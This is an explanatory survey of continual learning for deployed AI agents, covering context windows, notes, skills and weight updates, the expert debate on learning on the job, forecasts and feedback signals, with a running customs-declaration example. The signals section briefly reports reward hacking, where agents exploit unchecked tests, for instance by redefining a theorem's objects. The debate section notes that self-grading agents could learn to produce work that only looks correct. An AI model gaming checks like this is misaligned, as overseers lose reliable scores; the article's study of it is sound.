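# Continual learning and expert AI agents: how deployed agents could build domain skill from experience

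## What it means for a deployed agent to keep learning

Continual learning is a system's ability to make lasting improvements from a sequence of experiences without losing useful abilities it already had. The term comes from research on neural networks but now also covers AI agents, which are language models that work on tasks by calling tools (a database, a search engine, a program that edits files) and reacting to the results. An agent may do the same kind of work for the same firm every day, but most agents run on a model that stays fixed while it is in use. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that write their own procedures, attributes this to the cost and complexity of repeated retraining. What such an agent learns on a job therefore lasts only if it is stored outside the model.

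The research problem is older than language models. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work from 1989 showing that a neural network could lose what it had learned first when it went on to learn something else. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), the field that grew from this finding mostly assumed that learning happens in a separate training stage, that ability resides in the model's weights, and that training on outside data changes those weights. These assumptions need not hold for agents. An agent can learn while it works and keep what it learns in a file next to the model, and a person or the agent itself can make the change by writing a sentence.

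### The parts of an agent

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are integers that represent pieces of text, and produces more tokens. Its output depends on the input and on its weights, which are numbers set during training and normally fixed afterwards. The context window is the maximum amount of text, including both input and output, that the model can handle in one call.

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns it into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end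 of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

A hypothetical agent prepares customs declarations for one importer. Each declaration requires the shipment's net weight (the goods alone) and gross weight (the goods with their packaging). One supplier's packing list gives a gross weight of 500 kg, but the carrier's waybill for the same shipment gives 540 kg. The agent checks the supplier's product sheet and finds that 1,000 units at half a kilogram each weigh 500 kg without packaging. It concludes that this supplier writes net weight in the gross weight field, and enters 540 kg as the gross weight. If another shipment from the same supplier comes up an hour later in the same session, the agent can get it right immediately because the whole episode is still in its context window.

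The conversation stays in the model's context only because the harness keeps sending it. Bolin explains that Codex makes every request stateless, so each call to the model has to carry the full conversation so far. When the session ends, the harness stops sending that text. Anthropic likewise states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that each session begins with a fresh context window. The agent can no longer see the documents it read, its failed attempts, any correction from the user or the arithmetic that revealed the supplier's habit. The filed declaration and the unchanged weights remain, but the agent starts on the next morning's packing list from that supplier without anything it learned in this session.

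Some of the loss can happen earlier, when a conversation grows too long for the window and the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. In Claude Code, an instruction that the user gave only in conversation may be lost this way, but the harness reloads the project's main instruction file from disk. That file is part of the agent's persistent state, which is everything the harness keeps outside the weights from one task to the next, such as notes, skills and settings.

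### The update rule

An agent can therefore carry experience forward in its weights, in its persistent state or in both. Zhao and colleagues put this in one line:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ stands for the weights after $n$ updates and $s_n$ for the persistent state. The experience $e_n$ is whatever is available to learn from at that stage, such as records of tool calls and their results, test outcomes, or a correction from the importer's clerk. The update operator $U_n$ is the procedure that turns these into new weights and a new state. It may be a training run, a script that appends a line to a file, or a prompt that has the model review its own notes. The index $n$ counts updates, not tasks, so one update may draw on a month of declarations, and a single difficult declaration may lead to several updates.

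An agent with frozen weights is the special case

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1}),$$

in which only the state changes. It may seem odd to say that a system has learned when its model is exactly what it was before. But a model's behaviour depends on its input as much as on its weights. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write an agent's policy as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, the probabilities of its possible next outputs given weights $\theta$ and context $c$. Change $c$ and the policy changes too. A note about the supplier alters what the agent does as soon as the harness places it in the context, and does nothing at all while it sits unread on a disk.

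*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on the frozen case. Its agents play board games and the dungeon game NetHack. They start each game with a fresh context but inherit a stock of Python tools, written strategies and notes from earlier rounds. Between rounds, the same model reviews its training games and proposes changes to the stock, which must pass structural and executable checks before they take effect. The model is therefore part of its own update operator, so if it is poor at telling why it lost, its notes will also be poor, however many games it plays.

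The rule doesn't guarantee improvement, since a procedure that deleted the notes every week would also satisfy the equation. Continual learning is the narrower case in which the updates improve later work and preserve useful earlier abilities.

### Neighbouring ideas

An agent can perform better because it has learned or because its base model is stronger, so a high score alone does not show learning. In the harder of two chess settings that Singh and colleagues used, Claude Fable 5 began at 37.5% of the available points and averaged 73.3% over the last five checkpoints. GPT-5.6 Sol began near zero and reached 36.9%, roughly where the other model had started, yet the two improved by about the same amount. Separating learning from prior strength requires measuring the gain, which is an agent's score with its accumulated experience minus its score on the same tasks without it. In this experiment,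 the gain does not separate the value of having played the games from the value of the computing time spent building tools. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) also requires the tasks to share some hidden structure that the agent can discover and reuse, because otherwise a stronger model that learns nothing may score higher.

In online learning, prediction, feedback and update alternate as the data arrive. An agent can learn continually without it, for example by revising its notes in one batch each night. Some researchers set a stricter standard, which the nightly batch would not meet. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) requires a learner to update throughout one uninterrupted lifetime, with no resets and no outside signal about which task it faces or when the task changes. The distinction hardly matters to the importer, who needs next week's declarations to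 be right, and the looser definition, which allows batch updates, fits the agents that firms actually run.

Retrieval is harder to distinguish from learning, because both can use the same software. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software searches a collection of documents and places the relevant passages in the model's context. An agent that searches the customs code, which somebody else wrote and the agent's work never alters, is looking things up. The same search engine becomes part of a learning system if the agent's own corrected declarations are added to the collection. *Learning on the Job* (2026) compared the two approaches. An agent built on the model Mistral Large, with frozen weights and a memory that it filled from verdicts and corrections on its own work, succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version with a fixed document store. But storing experience is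 not enough to count as learning. Li, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, point out that many harnesses keep full logs and paste old text back into the prompt, where the relevant passage can become harder to find as the text accumulates. They would judge a memory by whether it improves later actions.

Finally, an agent may improve the way it learns. Li and colleagues distinguish an inner loop, which changes what is in memory, from an outer loop, which changes the rules for managing it. Adding a note on the supplier's weights is an inner-loop change. A new rule that every correction must lead to a check of the same supplier's older declarations is part of the outer loop, because it affects every later lesson. Outer-loop changes that are retained are usually called recursive self-improvement. An agent can learn a great deal about customs work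 without changing how it learns.

### Stability, plasticity, forgetting and transfer

A learner that keeps changing needs both plasticity, the capacity to learn new things readily, and stability, the capacity to keep what it already has, but the two conflict. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026), which deals with models whose weights stay fixed, measures both at each update: plasticity as the improvement on the current task, and stability as the average change on earlier tasks. Singh and colleagues define plasticity slightly differently, as the gain on unseen games divided by the cost of the learning that produced it. On that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Claude Fable 5 across three board games, although Fable 5 reached a higher level of play.

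Transfer is the effect of learning one thing on performance at another, and it can run in either direction. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) gives formulas for both. Suppose that an agent goes through $N$ stages of work in order, and let $A(i,j)$ be its score on the test for stage $j$ after it has learned from stage $i$, with $A(0,j)$ the score before any learning. Then

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j<N}\bigl[A(N,j)-A(j,j)\bigr]$$

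$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j>1}\bigl[A(j-1,j)-A(0,j)\bigr]$$

Suppose the customs agent learns to handle textiles, then machine parts, then food. It scores 80% on textiles just after learning them and 70% at the end. For machine parts, the scores are 85% and 83%. Backward transfer is the average of the two changes, −10 and −2, or −6 points. Negative backward transfer is forgetting, and a large loss is called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose also that learning textiles raised the agent's score on machine parts from 50% to 60% before it saw any machine parts, and that learning both raised its score on food from 52% to 66% before it saw any food. Forward transfer is the average of these gains, 10 and 14, or 12 points. It shows whether the agent learned something of general use or only the details of each stage.

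Forgetting is best known as a training problem, in which learning something new changes weights that old abilities also depend on. Written memory can also be forgotten, in what Li and colleagues call functional forgetting. The note still exists, but newer notes outrank it in the search, so it no longer reaches the context. Holding on to outdated facts also causes errors. If the supplier corrects its template in March, an agent that still treats the gross weight as net will start to introduce errors of its own. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls the failure to update a changed fact "catastrophic memorizing", and for that reason defines continual learning as growing competence in a changing world.

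### Domain expertise, and one lesson in four places

The goal of continual learning is domain expertise, which here means skill in one setting that is high, dependable and partly based on local knowledge. Most tests of AI systems measure how high the skill is, but dependability matters too. An agent that files twenty customs declarations a day and gets 95% of them right still files a wrong one every day, on average. Local knowledge isn't in any public text. A model may have read every published tariff schedule and customs manual without learning how a particular supplier uses its weight fields. Mirtaheri and colleagues describe the same kind of knowledge in office and software work, where the tasks in one environment share the idioms of a codebase, the conventions of a database or the quirks of an interface. An agent that has learned how a database is laid out can answer later questions with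 far fewer queries.

The lesson about the supplier can be stored in any of four places. One is the current context, where the lesson is the record of the episode, with both weights, the product sheet and the reasoning. The agent can use it on its next step.

As a note, it might read: "Supplier X enters net weight as gross. Take gross weight from the waybill. Found 3 June." Claude Code, for example, can write such notes. It keeps one file for each memory and an index, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, at the start of every conversation. The notes are plain text that the user can edit or delete. The model treats them as context, so it isn't guaranteed to follow them, and Anthropic warns that when two instructions conflict the model may follow either.

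A skill is a stored procedure, in instructions or code, that the agent loads when a task needs it. Anthropic advises users to move an entry from the general instruction file into a skill once it becomes a multi-step procedure. Here the skill could have the agent read both documents, move the supplier's figure to the net field, take the gross weight from the waybill, and stop for a human if the packaging seems to account for more than a fifth of the total. A skill helps only if the agent uses it. In the games studied by Singh and colleagues, the weakest learners often failed to use saved tools and notes that applied to the current position.

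The lesson can also be stored in the model's weights rather than as text. The model is trained on corrected declarations until it fills in the right field for that supplier's packing list without a reminder in the context. The training can be confined to an adapter, a small detachable set of extra weights, so that other customers' agents don't change.

| Where the lesson sits | What this makes easy | What this makes hard |
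|---|---|---|
| Current context | Using the lesson at once, in full detail | Keeping it beyond the session or a compaction |
| Note | Reading, correcting or deleting it, and handing it to another model | Getting it into the context when it matters |
| Skill | Carrying out several steps the same way each time | Loading it for the right cases and only those |
| Weights | Using the lesson with no search and no space in the context | Inspecting it, limiting its reach or taking it back |

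Li and colleagues list one further place, the model's stored internal activations. The model can reuse these quickly, but they work only with the model that produced them, and people can hardly inspect them. Practical systems increasingly store lessons in several places, and copies of the same lesson can then become inconsistent. For example, once the supplier has corrected its template, the clerk may delete the note but overlook the skill, which will keep entering a true gross weight in the net field until somebody finds the error.

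## The case that expertise needs learning on the job, and the case against

Researchers disagree about whether agents need continual learning to do expert work, or whether a strong enough model with access to the right documents is enough. The best-known case for needing it comes from Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) described spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which Patel later took to mean AI that could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.) The models tidied transcripts, picked clips to post and drafted essays with him. He rated their work five out of ten, which impressed him, but he couldn't make them better at it by giving feedback.

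Patel argued from this that people are useful at work less because of their raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. A language model keeps the ability it had on release. Users can teach it only by writing instructions, and instructions can't convey a skill that people acquire through practice. He concluded that until models learn continually, they will take over many tasks but few whole jobs. He guessed that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, AI would have eliminated less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He was answering Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who expected AI to automate white-collar work within five years even if progress stalled, because data on office tasks is easy to collect.

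### What makes a worker valuable

Patel returned to the value of human workers in a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist had told him that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel thought her value to her employer lay in her ability to learn many such small tasks without a training pipeline for each. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and automating the next small task would require another pipeline.

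Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on the first essay that learning on the job is very useful, but doubted that it was the main thing models lacked. He noted that AI agents in mid-2025 could not match what a human software engineer does in three hours, which is too short for much job knowledge to build up. He attributed the failures to models being bad at acting as agents, or being confused.

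Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point from experience in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves, and that users of its coding agent seldom complained that the model didn't know their codebase or hadn't been at the company for a year. Evidence from later in the year supports him on software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic presumably achieved this with models whose weights stay fixed between releases.

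Patel replied that coding is a special case because a codebase is an external memory. It holds most of what a programmer needs to know about a project, and few other jobs keep such a record. Amodei used the same point to argue that if an agent can get what it needs by reading the codebase, it learns in its context window what a new employee takes six months to learn.

Patel's reply concedes a good deal, since it attributes the difficulty in other jobs as much to a missing record as to a missing ability. Amodei thinks an agent could assemble that record itself. To edit Patel's interviews, it would watch the old ones, go through the edit history, read what viewers wrote online, and question Patel and his staff. The customs agent could do some of this. The waybills and product sheets that reveal the supplier's habit are on file, so an agent that looked at enough old shipments would find it.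 But if the clerk has a feel for which discrepancies customs officers care about and has never written it down, the agent would have to know enough to ask about it.

### Whether a model keeps only the ability it had on release

Patel himself reported an exception to this premise, in which a model improved within a session, but he denies that such improvement lasts. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first suggestions were bad. It began to suggest good ones after he rewrote several paragraphs and showed it the results, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

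Amodei puts more weight on learning within the context. He concedes that models need trillions of tokens of training text while people manage with far fewer words, but he calls this a real puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He places training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. A context window of a million tokens holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. Since training also gives models broad knowledge, he thinks existing methods may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and will get at least a large part of the way there.

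Patel objected that context windows had hardly grown for two years and that models handled very long contexts worse. Amodei called this an engineering problem, saying that developers have to train models at longer lengths and then find the memory to serve them. By June 2026 Patel had come closer to this view, asking in *the next paradigm* (2026) why an employee's first six months could not fit into the context window after a couple more years of progress.

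Greenblatt's reply is about learning by updating the model's weights. Patel had dismissed reinforcement learning (training that makes a model's rewarded behaviour more likely) because his editors became good without anyone building a practice environment for each part of their job. Greenblatt thinks people do something similar to reinforcement learning without one. They notice from a colleague's remark, or from the result itself, that a piece of work went well or badly, and they adjust. A model could do the same, but at present it would do it worse. It learns less from each example (it has lower sample efficiency), so it might need the clerk to correct a gross weight many times when a new colleague would need only one correction. It is also worse at judging its own work reliably when it is trained to score well on those judgments. An agent that graded its own declarations might learn to write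 ones that look right to it but aren't.

Greenblatt sees both gaps as matters of degree and thinks both are shrinking. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations and expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ soon, equivalent to more than three thousand lifetimes. On these estimates, a model that closed both gaps, learning as efficiently as a person from the same data and with the same computation, would become vastly superhuman in a single run. Greenblatt expects AI companies to reach high performance before that by spending more, using many practice environments and far more data than any person sees. For the podcasting tasks that started the argument, he thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably have been enough, but that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy product.

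### Whether instructions can carry a skill

Patel's best-known illustration is about teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student then tries to play Charlie Parker from the notes. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Patel thinks users have to teach language models this way. Even in software, where most things are text, he found that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it.

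The analogy overstates the problem by comparing the model to a novice. A new session begins with the same capable model that wrote the notes, without the memory of writing them. The note "Supplier X enters net weight as gross" would be enough for it, just as it would be for an experienced customs broker who had never heard of Supplier X. Patel's argument is stronger for knowledge that people have trouble putting into words, like his editors' sense of what will hold an audience.

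The LessWrong essay *When Memories Get Good* defends the opposite view, which it calls "prosaic" continual learning because it needs no breakthrough. The model does a task with everything it has found still in its context. Before finishing, it writes a few short notes for every future session to load, and detailed documentation that later sessions can look up. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of notes per task, the notes would fill half of a million-token window in 50 days. By then a new release might be available to inherit the notes and compress them. The essay attributes the poor results so far to the difficulty of writing good notes, because the model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and guess how that copy will read them. Developers could train for this by scoring a set of notes on how well a fresh copy does with them, mostly on similar tasks but also on unrelated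 ones, so that the model learns when to ignore them. The essay only sketches this training scheme and reports no experiment.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks better notes can't replace continual learning, which in his sense produces new ways of thinking as well as keeping track of information. A fifteen-year-old with an excellent filing system would still lack what twenty years in a profession would teach. His technical argument is that language models, which get most of their knowledge from predicting text that people wrote, can't imitate long-term learning. Suppose a model is trained to predict the moves of a game-playing program as it practises the Atari game Breakout, from random moves to expert play, and engineers then fix the model's weights. To keep improving as the program did, the model would have to work out, using only its temporary activations, how the learning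 rule would have changed the program's weights over millions of steps. Byrnes accepts that a network might manage a few such steps, but no more. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate someone who has studied a subject for a month, but can't reproduce the years of intellectual growth that lead to a new field.

He acknowledges that engineers might add a training loop that keeps changing the weights, but then the learning would come from the loop rather than from imitation. His argument is strongest against the hope that longer context windows alone would let a group of AI systems create new sciences. It is weaker for the customs agent, which already has the concepts of net weight, gross weight and supplier error and lacks only a fact. Professions may vary a great deal in how much of their expertise consists of such facts and how much consists of concepts a model doesn't have.

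### Skills trained in before release

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel adds that AI companies pay a whole supply chain of firms to build environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that training models in these skills beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn them on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

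One reply is that training a common skill once costs less than having every user's agent learn it again. Patel accepts this for using browsers and terminals, but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. Amodei gave Patel a different answer in February. He said Anthropic doesn't aim to cover every skill. Early language models were trained on narrow collections of text and generalised badly, and they began to generalise only when developers trained them on text from across the internet. He expects reinforcement learning to work the same way, with practice on many kinds of task producing a model that can handle kinds it never practised. If he is right, we can infer little from the practice environments about whether models will be able to learn on the job.

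David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, want to change how agents are trained. In the "Era of Experience" they proposed in 2025, agents would learn mainly from long streams of their own interaction with the world, instead of mainly from human text as they do now. Their rewards would come from the measured effects of their actions instead of a person's opinion of them. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. On *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the investor Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed argued that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its understanding of the world. Sutton objected even to the term "continual learning", since in his view all learning is continual. Their argument is more basic than Patel's, because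 it would apply even to a model that already did most jobs well. Oak Lab has yet to build its planned system, which is meant to have a trillion parameters and run on 20 watts.

### What copies could learn together

In his 2025 essays, Patel was pessimistic about the next few years, but he expected more from continual learning than many optimists did, because software can be copied. He argued in June 2025 that if thousands of copies of a model learned different jobs and merged what they had learned, the result might amount to a superintelligence without any further advance in algorithms. Greenblatt added that this could go slowly if efficient learning took a lot of computation.

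By December, Patel himself expected diminishing returns. The first thousand agents working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing the others had missed. A comment under that essay, apparently by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, suggests that pooling could also make up for inefficient learning. A company's agents as a group could notice which skills they lacked, build practice environments and retrain the shared model. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies at work they would still learn faster. The comment makes an exception for skills that copies can't practise in parallel, such as winning a war. The same limit applies on a smaller scale to an importer's odd supplier, because only one agent deals with it and copies at other firms will never see its packing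 lists.

### Whether automated research would close the gap

Kokotajlo agreed with much of Patel's first essay but gave flexible learning on the job a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, where Patel had said 2032. He expected that once AI could do the coding in AI research, and later the rest of it, discoveries that seemed years away would come within months. In December 2025 Patel found this very implausible. Researchers have looked for such a learning algorithm for most of a century, and he couldn't see how an automated researcher would find it if it couldn't learn as a child does.

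Patel no longer infers from the lack of continual learning that AGI is far off. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He was persuaded by progress in mathematics, where AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize, although it showed little ability to pose deep questions of its own. He argues that AI research rewards the same persistence on well-defined problems. But he still thinks that a model without continual learning can't do most jobs. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he repeated that missing learning abilities hold models back at work, and that GPT-6 can't be his video editor.

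Kokotajlo's own forecast has moved closer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion Patel published on 27 November, Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027, and expected models' need for so much data to "melt away" soon afterwards. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a feedback loop that strong a 10–20% chance within three years. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that AI will make experiments far easier, but doubts that this will make the models different in nature.

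Another objection bears directly on domain expertise. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR measured only AI's contribution to AI research. People who expect slower progress often think the bottleneck is elsewhere, for example in collecting data from other fields. An automated researcher might invent a much better learning algorithm and still have no packing lists from the importer's supplier. The agent would have to come across them on the job, or somebody would have to provide them.

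### Which premises can be tested

The game-playing agents that Singh and colleagues studied improved with fixed weights, so it is not literally true that a model keeps only its initial ability. How far such improvement goes is still an open question. An experiment could answer it by giving an agent six months of a single employer's work and comparing its gain with a new employee's. To settle Greenblatt's version of the dispute, researchers could count the corrections a model and a person each need to reach a given standard, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of models. Patel has proposed a similar but cheaper test, which measures how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen.

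Researchers could test the saxophone argument by comparing ways of storing the same experience. Three copies of a model would get the same month of work, one as a full record in its context, one as notes it wrote itself, and one as training on its weights. If the trained copy stays ahead on work that experts can't explain, even when the notes are as good as anyone can make them, Patel is right about tacit skill. If its lead disappears as models get better at writing notes, the prosaic view is right. Researchers could also turn Byrnes's thought experiment into a test by giving a model a long textbook on a field unlike anything in its training data and seeing whether it can criticise the field and add to it.

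The conclusion about jobs is much harder to check. Patel's figure of a quarter of white-collar employment assumed that progress would stop in 2025, and it didn't. A job that hasn't been automated also doesn't show that learning was the obstacle, because the model may be bad at using a computer screen, or the firm's lawyers may not have finished reviewing the contract.

### The forecasts so far

Several participants have made dated predictions, and those in *AI 2027* have been graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, they raised that figure to about 75%.

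| Forecast | Who made it, and when | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone solves continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, by January 2026 | Less than a month left, and researchers still call the problem open |
| AI companies release something in 2026 that they call continual learning | Patel, December 2025 | Partly borne out at best |
| A good chance of a solution within one to two years | Amodei, February 2026 | Due between February 2027 and February 2028 |
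| An AI video editor as good as a person with six months on the job, within one to three years (about 50/50) | Amodei, February 2026 | Due between 2027 and 2029 |
| Flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028 (50%) | Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Open |
| Learning on the job as easily and quickly as a person, by 2032 (50%) | Patel, June 2025 | Open |

Douglas's forecast, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in January, will probably prove wrong. In September, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked three researchers what technical obstacle might keep superintelligence from arriving by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra named unsolved continual learning as part of his default answer. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, also an AI company, agreed and added that models may not be able to check themselves well enough.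 Patel also cites September posts in which OpenAI reported how much its researchers spent on coding agents and Anthropic estimated the share of its AI research that Claude leads. Neither figure measures whether an agent gets better at a customer's job.

In that discussion, the closest match to Patel's own forecast for 2026 was the way Cursor updates its coding model, Composer. Charlie O'Neill of the model-hosting company Baseten described the process, according to 张 (Zhang) in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on the panel. Every five hours Cursor tests the latest version on an internal benchmark, then deploys it if it has improved and discards it otherwise. The three panellists expected the interval between releases across the industry to shrink from months to weeks, days and eventually hours, at which point they would call continual learning solved. *AI 2027* similarly describes weekly and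 then daily fine-tuning. But O'Neill warned that the common training methods cause catastrophic forgetting when developers make hundreds of small updates for a single company or task. Reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, so it preserves general abilities better but can add little new knowledge.

Patel still employs editors, but an agent now does part of the work that started the dispute. According to a sponsor's advertisement on the September episode's page, the agent reads his transcripts, consults a file of his preferences and proposes clips for him to review.

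## Where the learning signal comes from in ordinary work

An agent that proposes podcast clips gets a little information each time its user keeps or rejects one. It would get far more from a benchmark, where someone has prepared the tasks and scoring in advance. Feizi (2026), the founder of a company that sells tools for improving agents, points out in the talk *Continual Learning for AI Agents* that ordinary use often leaves only a log. The log may suggest that a customer was unhappy without showing what the agent did wrong or what it should have done. To learn from its work, an agent needs some way to judge it, and the available signals differ in how often they come, how much they reveal and how easily they mislead.

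### Errors, tests and checkers

The most frequent signals come from tools. If the customs agent leaves a digit out of a commodity code, the filing system immediately rejects the form and shows which field is wrong. An agent can receive dozens of such messages in a single task, and most of them identify the cause of the error or something close to it.

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps in mathematics. Its agents wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 of 72 problems with all its tools, but only 4 without the two tools that run a proof through Lean. Removing just one of the two did little or moderate harm, so the agent mainly needed some way to try a proof and see the result.

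A test covers only what its author thought to check. The filing system accepts both 500 kg and 540 kg, since both are plausible gross weights. Agents can also exploit what a test leaves unchecked. Arnal and colleagues' grader has to confirm that a submission leaves the problem's definitions unchanged, because a model could otherwise redefine an object and make the theorem trivial. Reward hacking like this does more damage when the score is also used to train the model.

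### Corrections, edits and silence

A correction from the clerk is more useful than an error message because it contains the right answer, but it comes less often. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses a simulated user of a coding agent, with response rates meant to resemble real sessions. The user accepts the result about 55% of the time, corrects a detail about 30% of the time and reports a failure about 7% of the time. These rates are rough, but they fit the common experience that people mostly accept work without checking it closely. The corrections are also terse. From "Put it in utils", the agent learns where one function belongs but has to guess the general rule.

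Agents don't always make good use of the feedback they get. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections.

Users also make mistakes, and an agent that turns every correction into a permanent rule will make those mistakes permanent too. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tested nine models on cases where a user's edit to the code conflicted with the correct solution. Models that revised or removed the edit more often tended to lose less performance. But in a good share of Claude Opus 4.8's failures, the model replaced the user's edit with a wrong fix of its own.

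Acceptance and rejection are available on almost every task, but each gives the agent only one ambiguous bit of information. If the clerk approves a declaration without opening the packing list, the approval is no evidence that the weight is correct. Rejections also have mixed causes. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) sorted developers' replies to code-review comments that agents had written. Developers rejected comments because they were false, because the agent had invented something, or because they preferred to do it differently. An agent that saw only the rejection might mistake a preference for a factual error.

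### Experts and late outcomes

Expert review is the richest learning signal and among the scarcest. Specialists can explain what the agent should have done, but, as Feizi notes, they can read only a small selection of sessions. A customs broker who reviewed ten declarations a month could teach the agent a lot about declared weights, but she might never see a declaration involving a supplier that ships only twice a year.

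Late outcomes, such as a rejected declaration or a bill after an audit, are closest to what the importer cares about. But they arrive after the session has ended and only for some cases, and they may have causes outside the agent's control. They also raise the problem of credit assignment, working out which steps caused a success or failure.

### Finding the step at fault

Suppose the customs agent had never compared the supplier's packing list with the waybill. It files a gross weight of 500 kg, and three weeks later the customs office rejects the declaration because the weight is wrong. The log has forty steps:

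- At step 9, the agent read 500 kg in the packing list's gross weight field.
- At step 14, it opened the waybill to get the container number. The same page gave a gross weight of 540 kg.
- At step 22, it entered 500 kg as the gross weight.
- At step 31, it checked that the net weight did not exceed the gross weight. Both were 500 kg, so the check passed.
- At step 40, it filed the declaration.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Here that is step 22, because the declaration would have gone through if the agent had entered 540 kg there. At step 9 the agent read the figure correctly, and at step 40 it only passed on a wrong number. The step the agent blames determines what it learns. If it blamed step 40, it would resolve to be more careful before filing, which wouldn't help. If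 it blamed step 9, it might stop trusting packing lists. Blaming step 22 leads to the right rule of comparing the two documents before filling in the field.

DeFA automates this reasoning. A language model maps how each step depended on the results of earlier ones, marks the steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces where each error came from and what it affected. For each candidate step, it then judges whether a correct alternative was available at that point and would have made the task succeed.

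Without such help, models are poor at finding the step where a run went wrong. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave failed runs to five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models named the exact step 43–52% of the time when runs averaged 9 steps, but only 25–39% of the time when they averaged 29. The test sets were small, but *AgentProcessBench* (2026) also found that accuracy at locating the first error fell by 11 to 22 points on the longest quarter of runs. Models would probably have similar trouble with a forty-step declaration.

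DeFA found the exact step in 49–53% of the same kind of runs, compared with 15–18% when the same models read the whole log and answered directly. On a benchmark with planted errors, DeFA reached 76–80%, but reading the log alone scored about 70%, so planted errors seem to be much easier to find than natural ones.

A model's internal activations may also contain information about errors that is missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open models. For one Qwen model, the classifier located the faulty step in 48% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%.

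Better diagnosis improves later work. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's findings into Trace2Skill, a system that turns records of past runs into written skills, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than without them. But finding the step that failed still leaves open what to change. In Feizi's example, a support agent cites an outdated policy, and the fault could lie in its memory, its prompt, a tool, the workflow or the model itself. Similarly, the importer could add a note about one supplier or have the harness compare the documents on every shipment.

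### A verdict compared with a correction

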